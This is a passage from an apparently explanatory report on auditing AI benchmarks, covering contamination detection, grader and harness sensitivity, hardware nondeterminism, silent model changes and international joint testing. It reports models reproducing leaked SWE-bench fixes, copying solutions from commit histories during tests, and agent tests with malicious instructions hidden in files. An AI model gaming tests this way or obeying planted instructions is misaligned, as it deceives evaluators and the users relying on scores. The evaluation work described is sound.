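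Later experiments compare tests from different years. *MathArena* (2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 exams of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, using human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models did 10 to 20% better on the 2024 exam than this comparison predicted. A search also found that problems similar to eight of those in the 2025 exam were already online.

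*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) applied the SWE-bench format to new software faults. The best system solved 22.96% of faults from projects already in SWE-bench and 18.89% of those from other projects, even though the other projects were generally simpler. With 500 tasks in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of five points, so the difference is at most weak evidence of leakage. *SWE-rebench* (2025) dates its tasks by month, which lets an auditor restrict a comparison to faults that arose after a model's release. Only GPT-4.1 did clearly worse on tasks from March and April 2025 than on those from January.

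An auditor can also remove suspect items from the old test. *BenchChecker* (2026) did this for the ten leading entries on two software benchmarks. Their scores fell by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench. These are relative drops, so 11.8% would take a score of 75% to about 66%. The drop was similar for different software built around the same model, which suggests that the advantage came from the model. However, scores can also fall without any contamination if the removed items were easier than the rest.

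A score that stays the same after duplicates are removed is just as easy to misread as one that drops. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined classifiers that detect brain tumours in MRI scans. It scored each one on the official test images, on the same set without images duplicated from training, and on scans from elsewhere. If the first two scores match, an auditor may decide that the benchmark was sound, and the study treats this as the more dangerous outcome. Scans left after deduplication may still share scanners or hospitals with the training data, so only the outside scans test whether the classifier would work in another clinic.

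### Detecting leaks from a model's behaviour

Most auditors cannot search the training data, so they look for signs of leakage in the model's answers. One sign is a gap between the model's scores on an old test and on a newer, closely matched one, but other signs take less work to find.

An order test relies on the questions in most benchmark files being in no particular order. A model that was not trained on the file should give the published order no higher probability than a random one. The auditor shuffles the questions 99 times and compares the model's probability for the published order with its probability for each shuffle. If the auditor reports a leak only when the published order is more probable than all 99 shuffles, the chance of a false alarm is exactly 1 in 100. Few behavioural tests have such a well-defined error rate. But the auditor needs the model's probabilities, which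 many commercial interfaces do not provide, and the test only detects copies that kept the order. It would miss the questions that Bordt and colleagues scattered through the training text, even at 144 copies each.

A completion test gives the model the start of an item and checks whether it reproduces the rest word for word. Long, exact matches are strong evidence that the item was in the training data, unless the text is guessable. The right comparison is with similar text from outside the benchmark. Earlier work cited in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) made this comparison and found that leading models reproduce SWE-bench's original fixes far more often than matched code from elsewhere.

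Other detectors give each item a suspicion score, based for instance on how confidently the model predicts its wording. Researchers usually report the probability that a leaked item scores higher than an unleaked one, which would be 50% by guessing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, leaked half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked solutions, to a 7-billion-parameter model, which raised its average score by almost 9 points. Several simple detectors reached about 73%, and one that also needs data resembling the training set reached 89%. The detectors did worse after a short round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, although much of the score increase remained. Control experiments ruled out the extra clean training data as the cause and suggested that the cause was the way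 this kind of reinforcement learning adjusts the model. In another setting, where the leak came last and the model was already a strong reasoner, almost all the detectors performed close to chance.

Leaks are also hard to detect when a model has seen the test items only a few times. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites a detector based on a model's internal activity that scored only 54% for items seen once and 52% for items seen twice. It also warns that some impressive results come from flawed comparisons. If all the leaked items are older than the unleaked ones, a program can tell them apart by their content without using the model.

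The order, completion and confidence tests all miss reworded leaks, because they detect training on the original text and the model was trained only on paraphrases. The filters that developers run before training have the same weakness. The best one that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed only 6.5% of the reworded copies they had found. Comparing a benchmark with its twin can also fail. The unleaked half of MuSR was in effect a perfect twin of the leaked half, and the model gained 20 points on both, so comparing them would not have revealed the leak. The researchers recommend also reporting results on a control, which is a different benchmark from the same field on which the model scores well above chance. A big gain on the target with no gain on the control is a warning sign.

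A positive result from these methods can therefore be convincing, but a negative result is only weak evidence that a benchmark did not leak into training. An auditor who finds no leak should report which test she ran and the smallest leak it could have detected.

### What canary strings can do

The European code of practice suggests canary strings, which help developers keep test files out of training. Auditors can also use them by asking a model to complete one. A model that correctly completes a long random string must have trained on some text that contained it.

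A model that can complete a canary string may have seen it outside the test, such as on a web page about canary strings. Failure to complete the string is even weaker evidence that the model didn't train on the test, because it may have seen the string too rarely to memorise it, or trained on copies without it. People who post a benchmark question on a forum seldom include the canary, and a paraphrase generated by another model won't have one. The string also can't keep the test out of training data if the developer chooses not to filter for it.

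Few benchmarks include a canary string. *Excess Separability* lists ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU as widely used benchmarks without one, and recommends that authors publish both a canary and a matched twin when they release a test. The auditor with the 400 harmful requests could add a canary to her file with almost no work, and it may prevent an accidental leak. Writing 800 requests and randomly reserving half as a twin would take more work, but would later let her measure a leak of individual requests.

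### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks that large developers used to report scores on, had leaked solutions and faulty tests. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three reviewers per task. The best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

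OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). In most of these, the tests required a detail that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name, or checked for features that the task didn't ask for. A model that solved every other task and none of these 82 would score 83.6%, so the leading models were already near the highest score they could legitimately reach.

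The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI picked tasks that a model had failed.

Leaked solutions help most on the faulty tasks, because the original fix contains the detail that the task leaves unstated. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which release of the software had introduced it.

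To see how far the problem extended, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the solution and could vary its approach. A second model judged how much the answers revealed, and a further check on the strongest cases made sure that GPT-5 hadn't given the solution away. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given little more than the task's identifier. The exercise shows that models from three developers were contaminated, but OpenAI didn't report how many tasks were affected, so the results don't show how much contamination raised the models' scores.

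In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set from Scale AI, where its probes had found fewer and milder leaks and no model had produced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, in July, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. A separate audit of the whole set, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI had checked the set for leaks before recommending it, but audited the tasks in detail only afterwards.

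### Answers found during the test

A model can also find the answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

Removing test items from the training data doesn't stop a model from looking up answers during the test, and neither does using a model that predates the test. Completion tests and canary strings won't detect these lookups because they leave no trace in the model. An auditor can find them in the transcript, where she can see the model open the commit history or search the web for the problem. She can prevent most of them by deleting later commits from the test environment and cutting off internet access. If the audited product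 normally has a browser, she would then be testing something users never get, so it may be better to leave the browser on and write questions whose answers aren't online.

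## Experiments that keep the model fixed and change the test

An auditor can also keep the model fixed and change the test. If the score changes by more than chance would explain, the cause must be the questions, the answer key, the software or the grader.

A well-known early case was a 2023 dispute over MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Meta reported that its model LLaMA 65B scored about 64%, but Hugging Face's public leaderboard showed about 49%. Hugging Face traced the gap to the test software. One program compared the probabilities the model gave the letters A to D, while the leaderboard's program compared the probabilities of the full answers.

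Similar gaps still occur. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) ran the open model Qwen2.5-7B through three widely used harnesses with nominally the same settings. The model's scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and 22.7 points on BBQ, a test of social bias. Each harness drew its own 300 questions, but chance differences between the samples would normally explain a gap of only about eight points. As in 2023, the harnesses were comparing the probabilities of different pieces of text.

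### Eight cybersecurity benchmarks

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, used four forms of evidence to audit eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general models that anyone can download, and four models specialised in security. They checked every benchmark for 15 kinds of fault and found at least two in each.

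| Evidence | What the researchers changed | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset audit | Nothing; they checked questions and answer keys | 238 wrong keys among 998 suspicious questions |
| Re-scoring | The scoring rule, applied to saved answers | 100.0% became 0.2% |
| Re-generation | The prompt or settings, with new answers | 0.0% became 85.9% |
| Paired evaluation | The way the model gives its answer | 45.7% against 86.6% |

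For the dataset audit, the researchers flagged questions on which at least half of the models agreed on an answer other than the official one. A model with web search then checked 998 of these against authoritative sources and found that 23.8% had wrong answer keys. This figure is a poor guide to the error rate of the benchmarks as a whole, because the flagged questions were the most doubtful.

Re-scoring the same answers under a different scoring rule isolates the rule's effect exactly. In one task, the model Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right. The benchmark's software left unreadable answers out of the total, so it reported 100%. On another benchmark, Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its whole response had to match the correct letter and 80.0% when the response only had to begin with it. That benchmark's software calculated both scores without specifying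 which one counted.

The largest re-generation effect came from a rule that stopped each answer at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break while it was still reasoning, so it never reached an answer and scored 0.0%. Without the rule, and with enough room to finish, it scored 85.9%. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on a benchmark that allowed five tokens of output. Microsoft's Azure service rejects any limit below 16, so the model never received a question, and the 0.3% came from a few letters in the error messages that the software counted as correct answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

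The paired evaluation scored the same questions in two ways, by the model's written answer and by comparing the probabilities of the options. Gemma-4 scored far higher with probabilities (86.6% against 45.7%), but Qwen3.6 scored higher with written answers (85.9% against 59.2%).

The largest shifts came from breakdowns that affected a few models. Changing the randomness settings on one benchmark raised Primus-Merged's score from 17.2% to 57.2%, but eight of the ten models moved by three points or less. An auditor who reads a few dozen answers will notice blank responses and error messages, but is much less likely to notice a scoring rule that lowers one model's score by two points, which can be enough to reverse a close comparison.

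Berriche and colleagues also ran all the benchmarks through a common harness, and nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. On a 100-question security exam, all four models specialized for security fell by three to seven places.

GPT-5.4 was both the grader in this harness and one of the models tested. To check for favouritism, the researchers had Sonnet 4.6 regrade the other nine models' saved answers, and the two graders agreed on 99.6% of verdicts. The researchers didn't repeat the runs to measure random variation in the models' answers, and the size of these effects may differ outside cybersecurity.

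### Prompts, scoring methods and graders

In the main experiment of *SafetyRepro*, Li and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They varied the prompt template, the randomness, the number of worked examples and the scoring method, which gave 48 combinations on most benchmarks. On XSTest, which measures whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, different combinations produced all six possible rankings of the three models. On TruthfulQA, the combinations split almost evenly for one pair of models, and the model that won less often was still ahead in 47.9% of them. But the TruthfulQA ranking was the same in all 12 combinations that used probability scoring.

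These counts give a half-point lead the same weight as a twenty-point lead, and each test had only about 295 questions, so some reversals may be due to chance. They still show that an evaluator who wants a particular winner can often find reasonable settings that produce it, which is a good reason to file the protocol in advance. Agents are also sensitive to wording. Princeton University researchers found that agents often handled failed connections well but could fail when an instruction was reworded.

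Changing a grader's instructions can change a model's safety score even when the model's answers stay the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them under 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Across the 12 versions, the share of DeepSeek V3's answers graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. GPT-4.1's share ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%.

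Most of the variation came from simple rewording rather than deliberate differences, such as telling the grader to examine each claim separately. The rate for copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the test, varied by up to 39.6 points, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. The rate for requests about chemical and biological weapons varied by 4.3 points, which is still a lot when the category's average is 5.5%. Zhang had no human verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show which wording produced the right verdicts.

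In a supplementary comparison of three grader models, rates were higher with GLM-5 than with the other two. But GLM-5's instructions included all the wordings that made Sonnet stricter, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the grader from that of its instructions.

Sonnet and GPT-5.4 agreed almost perfectly in the cybersecurity audit because they had an answer key. The auditor with 400 harmful requests doesn't have one, so she should have people grade a sample of the answers before she settles on the grader's instructions.

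A grader that writes its own criteria adds another source of variation. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran the same 95 agent tasks 23 times with a grader that wrote new criteria in each run. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If each task independently had a 69% chance of success, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points, so the actual scores varied at least that much.

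Simple programs that match answers to a key can be too strict. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) tested models on questions about images and used a language model to review the answers that the official program had marked wrong. On one benchmark, the reviewer accepted 28 to 48% of these answers, which added 7.5 to 10.8 points to the models' scores. On a benchmark of questions about charts, it accepted at most 4%. Because the review covered only answers marked wrong, it could only raise scores.

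### Corrected answer keys

Correcting an answer key can change a score by more than the share of tasks corrected would suggest. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) ran GPT-4 on the old and corrected versions of a benchmark of office tasks, and GPT-4's score rose from 49% to 57%. The corrections changed the key or the wording in only 8% of tasks. Other repairs, such as accepting correct steps in any order, brought the total to about 14%.

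Correcting a benchmark often changes models' scores more than their rankings. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) corrected labels in ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that models tend to get wrong. The best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5%, even under a lenient rule that still accepted the old labels. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.90, so about 95% of model pairs kept their order. This fits Hardt's argument for rankings over scores.

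Corrections can also lower scores. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a grading program that mistakenly checked the reference solution's result. Of 4,320 runs by four agents, 1,244 had passed only because of this fault, and correcting it cut the overall pass rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. The drop ranged from 24.0 to 33.6 percentage points across agents, so it affected which agent looked best.

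Removing badly written questions has a smaller effect. *BenchMarker* (2026) tested this with ten models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Models moved by up to two places in the rankings, more than when it removed the same number of questions at random.

According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), wrong answer keys can also spread, because people who build new benchmarks often copy labels from older ones. An auditor who finds the same result on two benchmarks should therefore check that the benchmarks don't share questions.

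### Faults in the auditor's own software

Some auditors test the benchmark as well as the model. They edit its questions and see whether the score changes only when it should. Changing a question's layout shouldn't affect the score, but on most tests reversing its meaning should.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, the same team as *SafetyRepro*, did this with two 7-billion-parameter models and 200 questions from each of five safety benchmarks. They logged every fault they found in their own software and sorted the faults into five classes:

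- Edits that never reached the model. On TruthfulQA and BBQ, the scoring program ignored every change to the answer labels, so the scores looked perfectly stable.
- Unreadable answers. A text-matching rule could read only 44% of one model's TruthfulQA answers, and the software counted the rest as wrong.
- Scoring that contradicts the benchmark's design. Mistral-7B scored 99% on CrowS-Pairs, a test of stereotyping, which looked like excellent fairness. The software had marked the more stereotyped sentence in each pair as the correct one.
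- Wrong margins of error. The software resampled the original and edited questions separately, although they belong in pairs.
- A measure that doesn't suit the benchmark. Qwen-2.5-7B gave the same BBQ answers when the researchers swapped the social groups in the questions. A fair model should do exactly that, but their measure treated it as a sign of a bad benchmark.

The team introduced one of these faults while fixing another. The new program looked for two particular words among the model's 50 most likely next tokens, usually found neither, and then gave a default answer. Measured sensitivity to layout therefore fell to exactly zero, which a reader could easily have mistaken for an improvement.

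The researchers propose six checks that a result should pass before anyone relies on it.

| Check | Requirement | Status in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Working edits | Under 20% of edits leave the scored prompt unchanged, and software can read at least 95% of answers | Partly in place |
| Original score | At least two standard errors above guessing | In place |
| Effect of layout and wording | At least one changes scores by 0.02 on average (on a scale of 0 to 1) | In place |
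| Margin of error | Each question stays paired with its edited versions | In place |
| Type of benchmark | The auditor states whether a change of meaning should change the answer | Proposed |
| Repairs | The auditor inspects the outputs after each repair and adds a test for the fault | Proposed |

A result had to pass six checks to count as "confirmatory", but two of the checks were still only proposals, so none of the ten results (two models on five benchmarks) could qualify. The lack of confirmatory results is therefore not evidence against the benchmarks. Three results were ineligible, three relied on unvalidated scoring programs, and two failed a numerical check. The other two, both on TruthfulQA, passed every check in place and counted as "exploratory".

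The study covers two models of the same size, five benchmarks, one prompt template and one random seed, so it can show that such faults happen but not how common they are. Other teams' software may have different faults. Even a confirmatory result would show only that changes in meaning moved the scores more than changes in layout did, not that the scores moved in the right direction.

The team mainly wants auditors to publish a log of the faults they found, with the affected figures before and after each repair.

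### The same settings on different machines

A model's answers can vary between runs even with randomness set to zero, when it always picks the most likely next token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that computers round the numbers they add, so a sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the number of requests a chip processes together. If two tokens are almost tied, a difference in the last digit decides which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may change.

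In one experiment from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a model's answer changed from the 58th token onward when the chip processed eight copies of the prompt together instead of one. Batches of 32 and 128 gave the original answer. The experiment used only one prompt, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Changing the hardware or batch size can have a large effect on a score when the answers are long and the test is short. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, all with randomness set to zero. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME exam had a standard deviation of up to 9 points, or about three of the exam's 30 problems. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared. An auditor with her own copy of the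 model can switch to 32-bit numbers if she has the extra memory and computing power they require, but one who uses a developer's interface usually can't choose the format.

Some hosting companies compress models, which can affect scores. In *SafetyRepro*, Li and colleagues compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions in 54 settings. The median difference was 1.7 points, but one score moved by 20.7. Providers can also handle text differently. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) traced one provider's odd results to a missing space at the start of each answer. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) confirmed that limits on text length also differ between providers.

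Some resellers may not supply the model they advertise. *KBF* (2026) tested 42 offers on 11 reseller platforms and found 12 inconsistent with the named model. Ten of the 12 were for Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive proprietary models in the survey. An auditor who finds a mismatch can't be sure which model she tested, and she can't tell from the mismatch alone how much a benchmark score would change.

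It is cheap to check whether hosted versions of the same model give the same answers. *Forty Questions* (2026) put 96 questions with one-word answers to 104 hosted versions of open models, four times each, for $7.20 in total. It then compared each version's answers with those from other providers of the same model.

### Models that change under the same name

A developer can change a hosted model without renaming it. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually flattering, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. An auditor who tested GPT-4o that week couldn't tell from the name which version she had. Hidden instructions, safety filters and server software can also change while the model's name stays the same.

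*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) argues that a finding is useful only if later readers can tell which system it describes. A system's name has "referential stability" if it leads to the same configuration for everyone who relies on the finding, for as long as they rely on it. If the name lacks that stability, the paper calls the finding "unbound". An unbound finding may be true of the system the auditor tested, but nobody can find that system again. If a second auditor gets a different result, the first may have made a mistake, the two procedures may differ, or the model may have changed.

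As a partial remedy, OpenAI included a code called system_fingerprint with each response, meant to identify the configuration behind it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between 11 March and 10 May 2026 by sending the same prompt, with the same settings, to six model names. Requests to "gpt-4.1" returned 223 different codes. Even the most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o from May 2024, had 37, and its most common code appeared in only 18.8% of responses.

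The code clearly can't identify a fixed system. But the study doesn't show that the models' behaviour changed, because it compared codes rather than answers or scores. OpenAI has not publicly documented exactly what the code covers, and some of the variation may come from harmless differences between servers. OpenAI now lists the code as deprecated.

Ristea and Mavroudis propose two remedies, one of which is cryptographic attestation. The developer runs the model in protected hardware that signs each answer and certifies the exact weights and settings. An auditor could then confirm, without seeing the weights, that the public gets the system she tested. This requires the developer's cooperation and equipment that hardly exists yet at commercial scale.

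Behavioural fingerprinting lets an outsider check whether a model has changed without the developer's cooperation, by regularly sending it a set of test prompts and comparing its answers with earlier ones. The comparison gives only a probability that the model is the same. A developer that recognises the prompts could also train a new model to answer them as the old one did, so Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some prompts secret and replacing them over time.

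If an attestation certificate covers server software and hardware, routine maintenance will change it, perhaps dozens of times in two months. An auditor would need to decide in advance which changes invalidate her findings. New weights or a new safety filter should invalidate them, while a new chip might require only a short retest.

### What a complete evaluation record would change

A complete evaluation record would remove most of the differences that come from undocumented choices. Berriche and colleagues looked up nine settings for each of their eight benchmarks, 72 in all. The documentation left 36 undefined and contradicted the released software on another eight, so an auditor could recover only 28 from it. One of these contradictions caused the 40-point change in Primus-Merged's score. The paper specified random sampling but the software never turned it on, so the evaluation record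 should come from the run itself.

A second auditor who has the saved answers, the scoring program and the answer key can reproduce the first auditor's scoring exactly. She can also apply her own rule to the same answers to see how much of a disagreement between their results comes from scoring.

An auditor who copies a test's settings would still see some differences wherever she has to generate new answers, because of the model's randomness and the rounding on different chips. She can measure this spread with repeated runs but can't remove it. She also can't use a record of the test to rerun a model that has been withdrawn. *CARE-MH* (2026) tried to repeat three mental health benchmarks and couldn't fully reproduce one of them, because the developers had retired the models that served as graders.

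A complete record of the settings does not correct a mistake in them. A second auditor who copied every setting, including the rule that stops at the first line break, would also report that Qwen3.6 scored 0.0%.

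## Joint tests in which several institutes examined the same model

Joint tests run by government institutes since November 2024 give the most direct evidence of how far apart two auditors' scores would end up if each tried to run the same test properly. A single team that changes a test on purpose learns only how far a score can move. Measurement laboratories have long had to deal with differences between testers, and their methods help in judging the gaps between the institutes' scores.

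### How laboratories measure agreement

ISO 5725, an international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, treats each result as the sum of three parts: the average across all laboratories, an offset specific to the laboratory, and a random error. When a laboratory repeats its measurement, the random error changes but the offset stays the same.

To estimate each part, several laboratories measure identical samples several times. The spread of each laboratory's repeats gives the within-laboratory variance, s_r², which describes repeatability. The between-laboratory variance, s_L², is the variance of the laboratories' averages minus s_r²/n, where n is the number of repeats per laboratory. The subtraction corrects for the random error in those averages. The sum s_r² + s_L² is the reproducibility variance.

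Suppose, as an invented example, that several institutes run the same test on the same model, with a within-laboratory standard deviation of 2 points and a between-laboratory standard deviation of 3. The reproducibility standard deviation is √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 points. The difference between two institutes' results has twice the variance of one result, so its standard deviation is √26, or 5.1 points. About 95% of such differences are smaller than 1.96 × 5.1, or about 10 points, so one institute could report 84% and another 76% without either being wrong. If a single institute ran the test twice, a gap of more than 5.5 points would be suspicious.

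Extra runs do little to bring the two institutes' results closer. If each institute averages ten runs, the within-laboratory variance falls from 4 to 0.4, but the offsets remain, so the 10-point limit drops only to 8.5.

Estimating the offsets well therefore requires many laboratories. With three, the true deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. Studies of chemical methods often use eight or more laboratories.

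Proficiency schemes use a similar set-up to check the laboratories instead of the method. An organiser sends every laboratory a portion of the same material, and each reports its result before it sees the others'. The organiser divides each result's distance from the accepted value by an agreed standard deviation to get a score. A score above 2 usually counts as a warning, and a score above 3 as a failure.

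AI auditors can confirm that they are testing identical copies of an open model by comparing content hashes. This gives them an advantage over chemists, whose samples of river water always differ slightly from bottle to bottle.

### The November 2024 pilot

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot by the US, UK and Singapore institutes. All three tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. Only the US institute ran MMMLU, a knowledge test in fourteen languages. The pilot used two test harnesses, Moonshot and Inspect. The Network, which has since changed its name, later wrote the guidance on automated benchmarks.

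On GSM8K, every institute gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore institutes used the same eight examples.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first results | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| SQuAD2.0 (F1, which gives partial credit) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The institutes exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the GSM8K gaps to how the software extracted the final answer and how much text the model could write while reasoning. Singapore's score then rose by more than six points.

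The three institutes' first GSM8K scores have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, and their final scores have one of 0.9. A proficiency scheme would count the first scores, because an ordinary auditor doesn't have institutes in two other countries helping to find bugs. But neither figure is a reliable estimate of the reproducibility standard deviation, because only three institutes took part. For the first scores, the true value could be anywhere from about 2 to 21 points.

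The UK and US institutes reported margins of ±0.6 and ±0.5 points for their GSM8K scores. These match one standard error for a test of GSM8K's size (1,319 problems), so they reflect the uncertainty from sampling the questions, and all three institutes used the same questions.

The SQuAD2.0 gap means something different because the institutes varied their prompts on purpose. The US institute had the model reason before answering and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the UK institute gave basic instructions and no examples. The difference of 9.4 points shows how much an auditor can gain by working on the prompt. In response, the institutes looked at the distribution of scores across prompting strategies and discussed pre-registering future experiments.

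That month the US and UK institutes also shared results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), the two institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", so neither institute's results could confirm or contradict the other's.

### Ten languages and one set of answers

The next exercise was much larger, but its lessons are more about grading than about running a test. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, February 2025) summarises it, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account. Institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK took part.

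The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages. They produced about 6,000 translated prompts from three existing datasets, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's instructions. Singapore's institute ran the tests in every language with the same harness and the same grader model. The institutes then had people judge the answers again in languages they knew.

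Japan and Australia also reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings on slightly different computing set-ups. These reruns were the closest the exercise came to a reproducibility test, but the Network's summary doesn't compare the scores.

The grader and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. The disagreement rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the model opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the grader accepted the answer.

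In Japan's detailed results, human annotators found 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable, while the grader flagged 41 of those 81 and no other answers. An auditor who relied on the grader would have reported a failure rate of 10% instead of 20%. For the other model, the grader flagged only 11 of the 30 answers that the annotators found unacceptable. The annotators could see the grader's verdicts as they worked, so a blind comparison might have shown more disagreement.

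Translation and local law also affected the verdicts. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds harmless. Canada's annotators pointed out that a prompt meant to test copyright violations involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which is out of copyright in Canada. When verdicts differed between English and another language, Vij and colleagues attributed over 80% of the mismatches to real differences in the model's answers and the rest to the people judging them.

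The exercise also had a cybersecurity part. Its reported total of over 130,000 prompts came from running 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark ten times each. The UK institute ran them on Mistral Large, along with Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, in English and Korean. Other members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes provided translations and helped analyse the logs. The network found that agreeing on prompts and using Inspect from the start saved time. Because one institute did all the runs, the results can't be used to measure variation between laboratories.

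### Agents, graders and annotators

The third exercise tested AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute summarised it in July 2025 in *International joint testing exercise*, and Seah, Zheng and colleagues published the full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, in January 2026. The participants came from the same countries and the European Commission, and they split the work into two parts.

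Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and file search. Some tasks were openly malicious, some hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page, and others were harmless but easy to handle unsafely. An agent passed if it refused a malicious request, ignored a hidden instruction, or completed a harmless task safely.

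| | Range across languages | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, Model A (larger, closed) | 33–57% | 46% |
| Pass rate, Model B (smaller, open) | 14–35% | 23% |
| Grader C's disagreement with people | 15–36% | 23% |
| Grader D's disagreement with people | 23–41% | 28% |

The pass rates come from human verdicts on a single run for each language and model. The automated graders were usually more lenient than people, and in one case treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as benign.

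The human verdicts also varied between countries. In the countries' own appendices, Model A's overall pass rate in English is 57.1% (Canada), 59.5% (Korea) and 60% (France). Of the 25 harmless English tasks, Japan passed Model B on seven (28%) and Australia on three (12%). Unclear rules for failed tool calls may explain part of the variation. Seah and colleagues observed that some annotators forced a pass or fail on unclear cases, while others more readily marked them "not applicable".

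The cybersecurity part most resembled a controlled experiment. The UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia agreed on a baseline for testing two open models, E and F, on Cybench and on InterCode, a set of 79 hacking tasks. They fixed the randomness setting, the tools and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and ran each task ten times. Each institute then varied different settings.

The ten attempts give an estimate of within-laboratory variation. When the institutes compared prompts, the standard deviation between attempts was about 2 to 3 points on Cybench and up to 5.5 on InterCode. Model E succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 49% of the InterCode tasks, and Model F did so for 57%. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

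There is no matching between-laboratory figure. The institutes' main statistical model had terms for the benchmark, AI model, randomness, prompt, tools and token limit, but not for the institute. With an institute term and a full baseline run from each institute, the same analysis could have estimated the offsets between institutes, although with only three institutes the estimates would have been rough.

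In that analysis, the choice of benchmark had the largest effect, and neither varying the prompt nor removing single tools made a significant difference. Higher randomness lowered Model E's success rate but not Model F's. The full report's list of key findings and UK AISI's earlier summary both swap the two models, so an auditor who read only the summary would adjust the randomness setting for the wrong model.

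Transcripts also revealed faults in the test itself. One InterCode task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of trouble with the test environment in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's.

### Singapore and Korea build the same test twice

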